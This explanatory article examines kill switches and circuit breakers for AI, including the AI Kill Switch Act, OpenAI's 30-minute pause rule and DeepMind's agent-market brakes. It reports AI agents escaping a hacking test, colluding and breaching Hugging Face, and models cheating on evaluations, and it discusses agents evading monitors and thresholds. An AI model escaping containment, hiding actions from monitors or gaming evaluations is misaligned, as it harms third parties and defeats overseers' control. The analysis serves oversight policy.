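# Automatic reduction of AI capability triggered by real-world catastrophe indicators

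## What it means to tie AI capability to signs of catastrophe

A catastrophe trigger for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that makes an AI system slower, weaker or unavailable when real-world signals cross a set threshold. The signals might be deaths, power failures or a crash in share prices. Other fields have long used similar rules. Stock exchanges halt trading after steep price falls, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when a safety reading leaves its permitted range. In AI, the rule would apply mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer as online services. Many of these models now work as agents that run code, use websites and operate other software with little supervision.

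As of early December 2026, no frontier AI service appears to work this way. General searches of the web, research preprints and news found none that cuts its own capability in response to casualty, grid or market data. These searches would miss any rule a company keeps private, and they did not separately cover robotaxi fleets, data center power contracts or trading software, where something similar may exist. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to halt AI systems, surveyed forty laws, standards and company frameworks and also found no frontier developer whose framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

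### A loop of four parts

The mechanism starts with an indicator, a measurable sign of the state of the world. A trigger defines when the indicator leads to action, using a threshold, a time window and any further conditions. The action is a capability reduction, which is any step that makes the AI system do less. A reset rule defines when full capability returns.

Suppose a company runs AI agents that can operate other organizations' computers, and worries that they might help bring down a power grid, through their own error or at an attacker's request. The company uses the number of households without electricity in one country as its indicator. The trigger fires if more than two million households lose power within thirty minutes and a second source, such as the grid operator's notices, confirms the outage. The agents then lose access to outside machines but can still answer questions.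 They regain access once the number has stayed below 200,000 for a full day and an engineer has checked their logs. The threshold for restoring access is much lower than the one for removing it because, with a single threshold, an outage hovering around it could repeatedly cut and restore the agents' access.

A thermostat works because the heater changes the temperature that the thermostat measures. Taking away AI agents' access can similarly reduce a power outage only if the agents were causing it. If a storm brought down the lines, removing their access does not restore power to any households, and the AI service stays reduced until repair crews finish.

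The reset rule tends to get the least attention. Perez found that existing stop provisions almost entirely neglect reopening. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework for responding when AI systems escape human control, proposes that systems first return in a "safe mode" for diagnostics and stay there until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

### Grades of reduction

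The mildest form of reduction is a rate limit, which allows the system fewer requests or actions per minute. The system is as capable as before, but any damage builds up more slowly, so people have longer to notice it. Gruetzemacher lists rate limiters on autonomous decisions among the brakes that a single company could install.

The next step up is to disable some functions, such as an agent's web access or its ability to run code, while the rest of the service continues. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026 with Astra, a model then in development. According to Perez, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, so it moved the model into isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access.

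In a fallback, work passes from the suspended system to an earlier model, a simpler system or people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026, had a partial fallback from the start. Classifiers, small models that sort requests by subject, diverted any request involving cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, regardless of what was happening in the world.

Suspension withdraws a service but keeps everything needed to restore it. Fable 5 was also suspended. Three days after its release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to Perez, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1, after training a new classifier against the bypass that had worried the government.

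Shutdown, the most severe grade, stops the computers themselves and is the hardest to carry out from outside. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an escaped AI system. Officials would first have to find the right machines, and cutting grid power may not stop them, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Even a successful shutdown does not recall instructions that an agent has already sent. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt in a "safe state", a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm, but Perez points out that the Act does not define the term.

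Legislators have also started to write graded responses into bills. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their AI systems, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026).

### Internal and external indicators

Households without power are an external indicator because anyone can count them without access to the AI system. Internal indicators come from the system itself, through capability tests before release or monitoring of its behavior in use. Nearly all current practice relies on internal indicators. Astra's hacking tests are one example. Another is the tripwire, a monitor that shuts an AI system down if it appears to behave dangerously. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) credits the idea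 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Some thresholds are stated as real-world harm but depend on a judgment about what a model could do. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* analyzes possible danger levels for AI models, measured by the cost of an attack on the grid. It finds $100 billion poorly suited as a trigger for costly precautions and suggests that $10 billion might serve better. A model would cross such a threshold when a tester judged that it could enable an attack of that size, even if no attack had happened. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 also relies on forecast harm. The government could block a model's release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Safety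 advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised a revision, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Commercial tools for controlling agents come slightly closer to using external triggers. PointGuard AI's *Circuit Breaker (Agent)*, a security vendor's product glossary, lists incident tickets, regulatory alerts and threat intelligence feeds among the signals that can halt an agent, along with error rates and excess spending. The first three are mostly other people's reports about computer security, which are much less direct signs of catastrophe than a death count or a grid reading.

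### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as its conditions are met, while a discretionary one lets an official or executive decide whether to act. Laws on stopping AI are overwhelmingly discretionary. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", but Perez doubts this power would work in an actual emergency because it is spread across so many agencies. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies require a temporary suspension after a serious incident if they find it necessary. The planned SAFE AI Act in the US House of Representatives would add an emergency power over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", but its announcement gives no numerical threshold for that danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,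 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Even the most ambitious proposals depend on someone deciding to act. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an international "Off Switch" for AI development, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt it on demand.

Automatic cutoffs have rarely stopped AI systems in past incidents. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In another 209, an institution stopped it, either a company withdrawing its product or an agency, court or infrastructure provider. A technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in real time in only 32. The database probably undercounts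 these cutoffs, since one that prevents harm is unlikely to make the news.

When stopping a system is left to people's discretion, they may also fail to act. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop in these data, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Perez compares this with an escalator accident in Massachusetts in February 2026. Riders walked past a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

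Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers suited to accidents, such as several AI systems locked in a feedback loop too fast for people to follow, because breaking the connection ends the problem. He prefers deliberate steps against an AI system that is actively resisting control, with officials authorizing the steps one at a time and keeping them in place until they have verified the result. He would generally not let automatic triggers start the harshest measures, such as shutting down power grids, because of the harm a mistake could do. If a circuit breaker fails, he wants it to leave the AI disconnected.

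A dead-man switch takes that default further by acting when an expected signal stops arriving. *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System* (Rosenfeld, 2026) describes a system that would cut power to data centers and network hubs every week unless operators intervened. Expiring licenses for AI chips would work on the same principle.

### Three situations behind one reading

A count of two million households without power can have quite different causes. If the AI caused the outage, for instance by breaking into a utility's control software, reducing its capability addresses the source but may come too late to end the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people and other systems may already have acted on what the AI produced.

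A storm might cause a power outage that AI agents could then make worse. Attackers might use the agents against utilities while repair crews are busy, or against people who have lost their phone connection. Disabling a few of the agents' functions could be sensible in this case, though it would not restore power.

Reducing AI capability adds to the catastrophe when the response depends on the AI. Engineers may be using the same model to plan the restart of the grid, and hospitals may be using it to move patients. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) instead sets out a requirement that deployments never create dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown, which in practice means having a fallback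 ready in advance.

One blackout can involve all of this at once, and the number of households affected will be the same whatever the mix. A trigger therefore needs information about causes, which arrives slowly. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. According to Perez, OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. If a trigger waits for that kind of proof, it will usually fire after the damage is done, but firing sooner will sometimes mean reducing an AI service's capability over an outage caused by weather.

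One way around the problem is to put fail-safe mechanisms on the systems that AI could disrupt, rather than on the AI. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) recommends them for stock markets, power grids and supply chains, where they can limit a cascading failure regardless of its cause. These mechanisms don't restrict the AI system, so it could still cause another failure.

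### False trips and missed trips

A false trip occurs when the trigger fires but the danger it was built for is absent. A missed trip occurs when the danger is present but the trigger fires too late or not at all. Both definitions depend on the trigger's purpose. If the trigger is meant to catch outages caused by AI, firing on an outage caused by a storm is a false trip, even though the outage is real and the count is correct. If it is meant to keep attackers from exploiting any large outage, the same event is a proper trip. A company therefore has to decide which danger the trigger is for before it can say how well the trigger performs.

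Reducing one of the two errors makes the other more likely. The Alan Turing Institute's *Runtime Monitoring and Circuit Breakers*, a guide to monitoring AI systems in operation, lists this trade-off first among the limitations, saying that sensitive settings cause excessive false alarms and conservative ones may miss genuine failures. It adds that an unnecessary interruption can do more harm than the fault it was supposed to prevent.

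The rarer the danger, the more false trips there are for each real one. A rule that checks its indicator every hour makes 8,760 checks a year. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false trip, the service goes down unnecessarily about nine times a year. If the real danger occurs once in twenty years, there will be roughly 175 false trips for each real event, and operators will probably have disconnected the trigger long before then. To average one false trip in twenty years, the rule needs an error rate of about one in 175,000 per check. A higher threshold or a second source can help reach that rate, but will also cause more missed trips.

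### Why outside signals still appeal

Despite these odds, external indicators are attractive mainly because they require no insight into the model. Internal indicators require that insight, and the model can interfere with them. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that an AI system with full control of its hardware might bypass or remove its tripwires. Perez cites a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which every frontier model tested tried to cheat in evaluations and none reliably admitted it. A utility's outage count does not depend on the model's honesty, though people may have reasons to falsify it.

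External indicators can also reveal harm that the developer missed. Hugging Face's defenders could act because they saw an intrusion on their own servers, even though they had no test results for OpenAI's agents and could not see the agents' reasoning.

An automatic rule based on outside signals might help most by acting quickly. Perez judges that courts and agencies can stop an AI system once its harm is visible, but that they are too slow when a catastrophe unfolds faster than evidence can be gathered. A trigger with a thirty-minute window doesn't require anyone to build a case first. It would help much less with the other weakness he identifies, small harms that someone has to interrupt before they add up, because harm spread thinly over many places and months may never cross a threshold.

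## The AI Kill Switch Act and its casualty and damage thresholds

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) is a rare US bill that ties government power over an AI system to a count of deaths. It would let the Department of Homeland Security slow or stop a system after ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, among other triggers. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026.

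The details come from the sponsor's draft of July 13, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Two accounts of the introduced bill agree with the draft on the main figures. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same coverage tests, reporting deadline and fines, and PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill tracker's summary, gives the same thresholds for deaths and damage. The introduced bill's wording may still differ slightly from the draft's, which matters because some of the bill's effects depend on single words.

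### Who the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others, for instance through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

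The revenue test may leave a gap for new models because the draft counts revenue "from such technology" in the previous year. If "such technology" means a single model, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, could not have met the test before January 2027. Counting revenue from all of a company's large models would close the gap, and the Secretary could settle this by rule.

### Four kinds of covered incident

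The government's emergency power depends on a "covered incident". The draft lists four kinds, all of which must happen outside structured testing:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.
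- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

Only the casualty and damage test uses an external indicator. The other three kinds of incident require no harm, so the casualty threshold of ten is less important than it looks. If an AI agent kills three people while pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, the government can act without the threshold being met, because that is a loss of control. The threshold matters mostly for ordinary errors, where a system pursues the right goal badly.

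The threshold also lacks details that an automatic trigger would need. It has no time window, so it is unclear whether ten deaths spread over a year count together. The draft names no source for the death count and does not define economic damage. If a fall in a company's share price counts, a single hack could cause more than $100 million in damage within minutes.

### Graduated measures and fines

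Companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The draft lists gentler measures only as things the Secretary must consider when writing the rules. These include throttling, disabling a single capability, and moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu presents throttling as a firm requirement, but in the draft it depends on the rules that CISA writes.

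An emergency order under the Act must be proportionate to the incident and "may include" the four required actions. That wording probably allows the Secretary to order a company to fall back to an earlier version, but a company that had never prepared to do so might be unable to comply quickly.

The Act sets fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The smallest company under the Act earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system, so the higher maximum is roughly fifteen times that amount. A company is not fined for a minor or technical violation if it corrects the violation within 30 days of discovering it.

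### From harm to order

Suppose a hospital chain uses an AI agent to adjust drug infusions, and after a software update the agent misreads a unit of measurement. Between March 1 and March 5, twelve patients die of overdoses. Their doctors at first blame the patients' illnesses. On March 24 the chain's investigators trace the deaths to the agent and tell the developer. The developer is now aware of a covered incident and has 15 days to report it. It files on the last day, April 8.

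The Secretary then consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and decides whether a covered incident has occurred. The draft sets no deadline for this decision. If the Secretary makes the finding and issues the order on April 13, six weeks will have passed since the first death. The company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It has until April 15 to petition the Secretary for reconsideration, but a petition does not suspend the order. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition is considered refused. The company also has until June 12 to petition a federal appeals court.

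The government could move much faster, since the Secretary need not wait for the company's report. If the cause were obvious, an order could follow within hours. But the draft doesn't require the Secretary to issue one. The Secretary first "determines" that an incident has occurred and then "may" order a response, however many people have died. An official's hesitation can therefore keep a response from being triggered even when the count is prompt and correct.

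The draft also does not state when an order expires or what a company must show to end it. The petition is a poor substitute for a reset rule because it is due within 48 hours, probably long before the developer in this example could find the fault, fix it and test the result.

### The attribution problem

Even after twelve deaths, a finding under the casualty test requires someone to establish that the AI system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and that this caused the deaths. In the hospital case, causation could be disputed because the patients were already ill. If a nurse approved each change of dose, the developer could also argue that the nurse's decisions caused the deaths.

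Much of the evidence would be in the developer's and hospitals' records. The draft requires the company to preserve its records once it receives an order, but the order comes after the finding that those records would help support. The Secretary could subpoena them earlier, but only if they still existed. CISA's rules might fix this by requiring companies to keep records from the start.

It is also unclear when deaths from a deliberate attack would count. The draft covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" but does not define "operator". Suppose an attacker uses an AI agent to disable a hospital's computers, and twelve patients die. If the attacker is an ordinary customer, the deaths could well count, because neither the developer nor the company running the service intended the attack. If the attacker runs the service, and is therefore its operator, the deaths count only if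 "or" means it is enough that the developer did not intend the attack.

Misuse can also fail the causation test. If a person poisons a water supply by following a model's instructions, a court might treat the person's act, rather than the model's conduct, as the cause of the deaths. The loss-of-control provision would not cover this case, because the model pursued no goal of its own.

A permanent investigating body could make such findings more reliable. A bipartisan bill from November 2026 would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Careful inquiries take time, so a board's conclusions would probably help more with ending or correcting an order than with issuing one.

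### A rule based on numbers alone

A purely numerical rule would trigger at ten deaths or $100 million in damage, whatever the cause. It would need no investigation and would catch deliberate misuse. But about three million people die in the United States each year, so the rule would reach its ten-death threshold in under two minutes. Counting only deaths from single sudden events would help, but bus crashes, fires and tornadoes would still trigger it.

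Damage is no better as an automatic trigger. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration counted 27 weather and climate disasters in 2024 that each cost at least $1 billion, ten times the bill's threshold. A rule that ignored the cause of the damage would have reduced AI services for these disasters more than twice a month on average.

A more refined rule could monitor only the places where the AI is used. Suppose the infusion agent runs in 100 hospitals that together normally have 200 deaths a day, or 1,000 over five days. If deaths occur independently, chance alone typically moves that total up or down by about 32, the square root of 1,000. An increase would stand out clearly only if it reached about 95 deaths, three times the typical variation. The rule would therefore miss an incident that caused twelve extra deaths, even though a pharmacist could recognize it by reading the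 infusion records.

Congress could drop the intent requirement more easily than the causation requirement. It could count all deaths that an AI system's conduct causes, whoever intended them, so that the Act would cover more misuse. Dropping the causation requirement would mean accepting either frequent false triggers or a threshold far above ten deaths.

### Reporting thresholds in California and New York

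State laws use similar thresholds for a milder purpose. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025) described California's SB 53, then a bill, as requiring AI firms to publish safety protocols and report "critical safety incidents". The enacted law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's October draft bill used the same two figures. Developers must report such harm to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law does not let that office order them to slow or weaken a model.

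SB 53 also has lower thresholds for some events, such as a loss of control that injures one person, which must be reported. The law deals with misuse more directly than the federal bill because its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, whatever the developer intended.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. In both states, a report does not automatically lead to any reduction in AI capability.

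The federal bill has lower harm figures even though a mistaken shutdown order does far more harm than a mistaken report. The difference matters less because an official makes the final decision once the federal threshold is met, a check that an automatic shutdown at ten deaths would lack.

Congress may also limit what states can require. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, a November 19 outline from Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, would instead preserve state laws with stronger protections, but the sponsors had not yet published matching bill text.

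### The June 2026 withdrawal

A month before Lieu introduced his bill, the US government forced two AI models out of service without a casualty threshold or any published indicator. It acted after Amazon researchers found and reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

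At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive covered only foreign nationals and that Anthropic complied with a wider shutdown.

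Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reporting that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but the comparison addresses whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere, which a published indicator would have had to establish.

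On June 26 the government approved restoring access to Mythos 5 for a limited group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after its withdrawal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, a standard that another company could hardly use as a rule for restoring access.

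Anthropic then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak already causing devastating damage to power grids or banks, the company promised to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. This promise comes closer to relying on an external indicator than most company policies do, although people would still have to connect the damage to the jailbreak.

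In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Lieu's office cites the June withdrawal and the OpenAI breach at Hugging Face as problems the bill addresses. Neither fits the bill's definition of a covered incident well. The Amazon report involved no deaths, major damage or loss of control. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast notes that it may therefore not fit the bill, which excludes structured testing and focuses on systems that companies offer to others. But OpenAI's agents left the test environment, and a court could treat their actions outside it differently.

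### What companies gain or lose by reporting

The 15-day period starts when a company "becomes aware" of a covered incident, so a company that investigates complaints slowly gets more time, while one that looks hard for harm may be the first to supply the evidence for an order against itself. To offset this, the draft keeps nonpublic submissions confidential and requires the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure and good faith when setting fines. Confidentiality makes reporting safer for the company but prevents outsiders from checking whether the government responded.

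For a large company, the fines may be too small to change this calculation. A full suspension costs a company its daily revenue from the system. If that revenue is above about $730 million a year, the loss exceeds the maximum fine of $2 million a day for failing to report. Above about $7.3 billion a year, it exceeds even the $20 million fine for defying an order. This comparison leaves out the computing costs that a suspension saves and the damage to the company's reputation if the concealment is discovered. The government could also seek a court order, so a company could not count on being able to continue by paying the fines.

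The Trump administration has tried both pressure and leniency. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By November it was urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the news page of Emergent, a software vendor. Limiting liability could lead to more reports, but it would do little to persuade a company that mainly fears a shutdown order.

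### Support, criticism and status

Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes one supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that reliable controls would help companies sell AI for higher-stakes work. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu also cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence of support for the emergency power, because being able to shut down a system is different from letting the government order a shutdown.

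Under the draft, an emergency order requires a finding that an incident has already occurred, though concealment or loss of control could count as such an incident before anyone is hurt. Credible risk matters only for the graduated measures that CISA might require. Some supporters describe a broader power. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

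TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises business users' concern about losing a service they depend on. The draft only partly addresses this concern. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the order provision does not repeat that duty. In the hospital example, an order to shut down the whole model could also disable agents that were working safely elsewhere.

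Another objection is that the government should first use its existing powers. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports Republican complaints that federal agencies are not enforcing existing laws. The June withdrawal shows that existing powers can remove a model within hours, but it also shows why a company might prefer a specific statute. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts". Lieu's bill would add a formal finding, a report to Congress and a route to court, but it sets no standard of evidence for the finding.

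In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. PRIA lists twelve cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans, the latest of whom joined on October 19. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on November 18, and he wants the bill passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress meets in January. If it does not pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

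## Proposed and existing brakes on AI agents and services

AI companies already run their own brakes, but none they have described relies on signs of catastrophe in the outside world. OpenAI has published the most detail about its brake, which it introduced after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds that an AI agent has probably violated a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

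Staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the agent, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act an unsure official can leave it running. But people still make the decision, and the agent keeps working if they ignore the page. OpenAI's technical report on the incident mentions software in development that would end a test if the paged staff did not respond within a short time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's end goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company also told two House Democrats that its engineers were working on automated shutdown, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

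The half hour starts with the page, and OpenAI aims to issue that alert within 30 minutes after its monitors pick up concerning activity. A pause could therefore come an hour after detection even if everyone meets the targets. An hour is quick for an investigation, but agents can act faster. During the July incident, one agent gave another six minutes to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems.

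OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After concluding on August 7 that Astra might have critical hacking ability, it extended the requirement to all of Astra's tool use. It estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. Pauses also delay research, which gives the company a reason to prefer the false-alarm explanation.

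### Warnings before the July break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off. In late May, an internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent use an improvised message board and agents reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required.

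The new rule might not have changed that decision. The alert was accurate, but staff could have dismissed it as expected behavior because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. The rule would have helped only if staff had to pause for any real violation, including one that looked harmless.

On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the internal software service that hosted their message board. This time OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI had no adequate rule for when to resume testing, because it restarted the tests before the people leading the response understood that the agents had been cooperating.

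The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own alert, so an external indicator was available before the internal one. But nobody had connected the break-in with OpenAI's agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to check whether the intrusion had affected its data. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. A precautionary rule that paused hacking tests whenever another company reported an intrusion by an AI agent could have prevented that last step, but it would also have paused the tests after every report unrelated to OpenAI.

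OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which would have left ample time for the 30-minute rule to work. But OpenAI improved those monitors knowing about this incident, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

Stopping the models also took longer than deciding to stop them. OpenAI began ending the hacking tests on July 19 and reported that it had shut down all work with the model family by July 23. On July 29 it found and stopped one more version that was still running.

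### Automatic stops in customer products

For Astra customers, the brake is already partly automatic. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a monitoring system pauses or ends a conversation if the agent may have misread the user's instructions in a risky situation, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Sometimes the user can read the findings and let the agent continue, but in other cases the conversation cannot be resumed.

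OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that a flag from the monitor does not prove the agent did anything wrong. The monitor runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for approval, so the agent may already have deleted files, for example, by the time the conversation ends.

Automation is easier here because each stop affects only one conversation. If a service handles a million conversations a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in 10,000, a hundred users lose some work. If each of those errors suspended the whole model instead, the service would go down a hundred times a day.

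Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, so the operator does not have to find and shut down the computer running the model.

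### DeepMind's circuit breakers for agent markets

Monitoring individual agents may miss dangers that arise only when many of them interact. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), proposes brakes for whole populations of agents. It argues that human-level general intelligence could first emerge from a network of limited agents that trade services and combine their skills, without any single model having it. The paper proposes confining such agents to a controlled market with built-in circuit breakers and monitored connections to the outside world.

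A circuit breaker could respond to a rapid rise in transactions between agents, to one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, or to the rate at which agents create new tools. The mildest responses would be local, such as higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents. A fee of one cent per offer would cost an agent ten cents an hour if it made ten offers in that time, but $1,000 if it made 100,000. The most severe response would pause all non-essential agent activity. Somebody would have to decide beforehand which activity is essential, because an agent ordering a hospital's blood supplies may look much like any other buyer.

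Under the proposal's reset rule, a halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume once analysts had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. OpenAI's restart on July 7 would not have met these conditions.

Tomašev and colleagues also want automatic limits on capability. If existing agents began creating new ones unusually fast, or success rates on benchmark tasks suddenly jumped, the system could quarantine the agents involved and restrict their computing resources. In an emergency, the operator could disable high-risk functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

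Benchmark scores are internal indicators, while the others, such as counts of transactions, new agents and new tools, are external to the models. But all of them measure the agents and their market, not harm to people outside it. Transactions might triple during a holiday sale without any danger, and an agent might cut off a town's water with one ordinary-looking instruction that barely changes the transaction count. This gap between what an indicator measures and the harm it stands for is called basis risk.

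Advanced agents would probably learn to stay just below fixed thresholds. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend changing the trigger conditions and hiding them from the agents, much as financial auditors do not announce everything they will check. But if the conditions are secret, customers cannot plan for a halt, and outsiders cannot check whether the operator applied its own rule.

### Stopping agents that cross company lines

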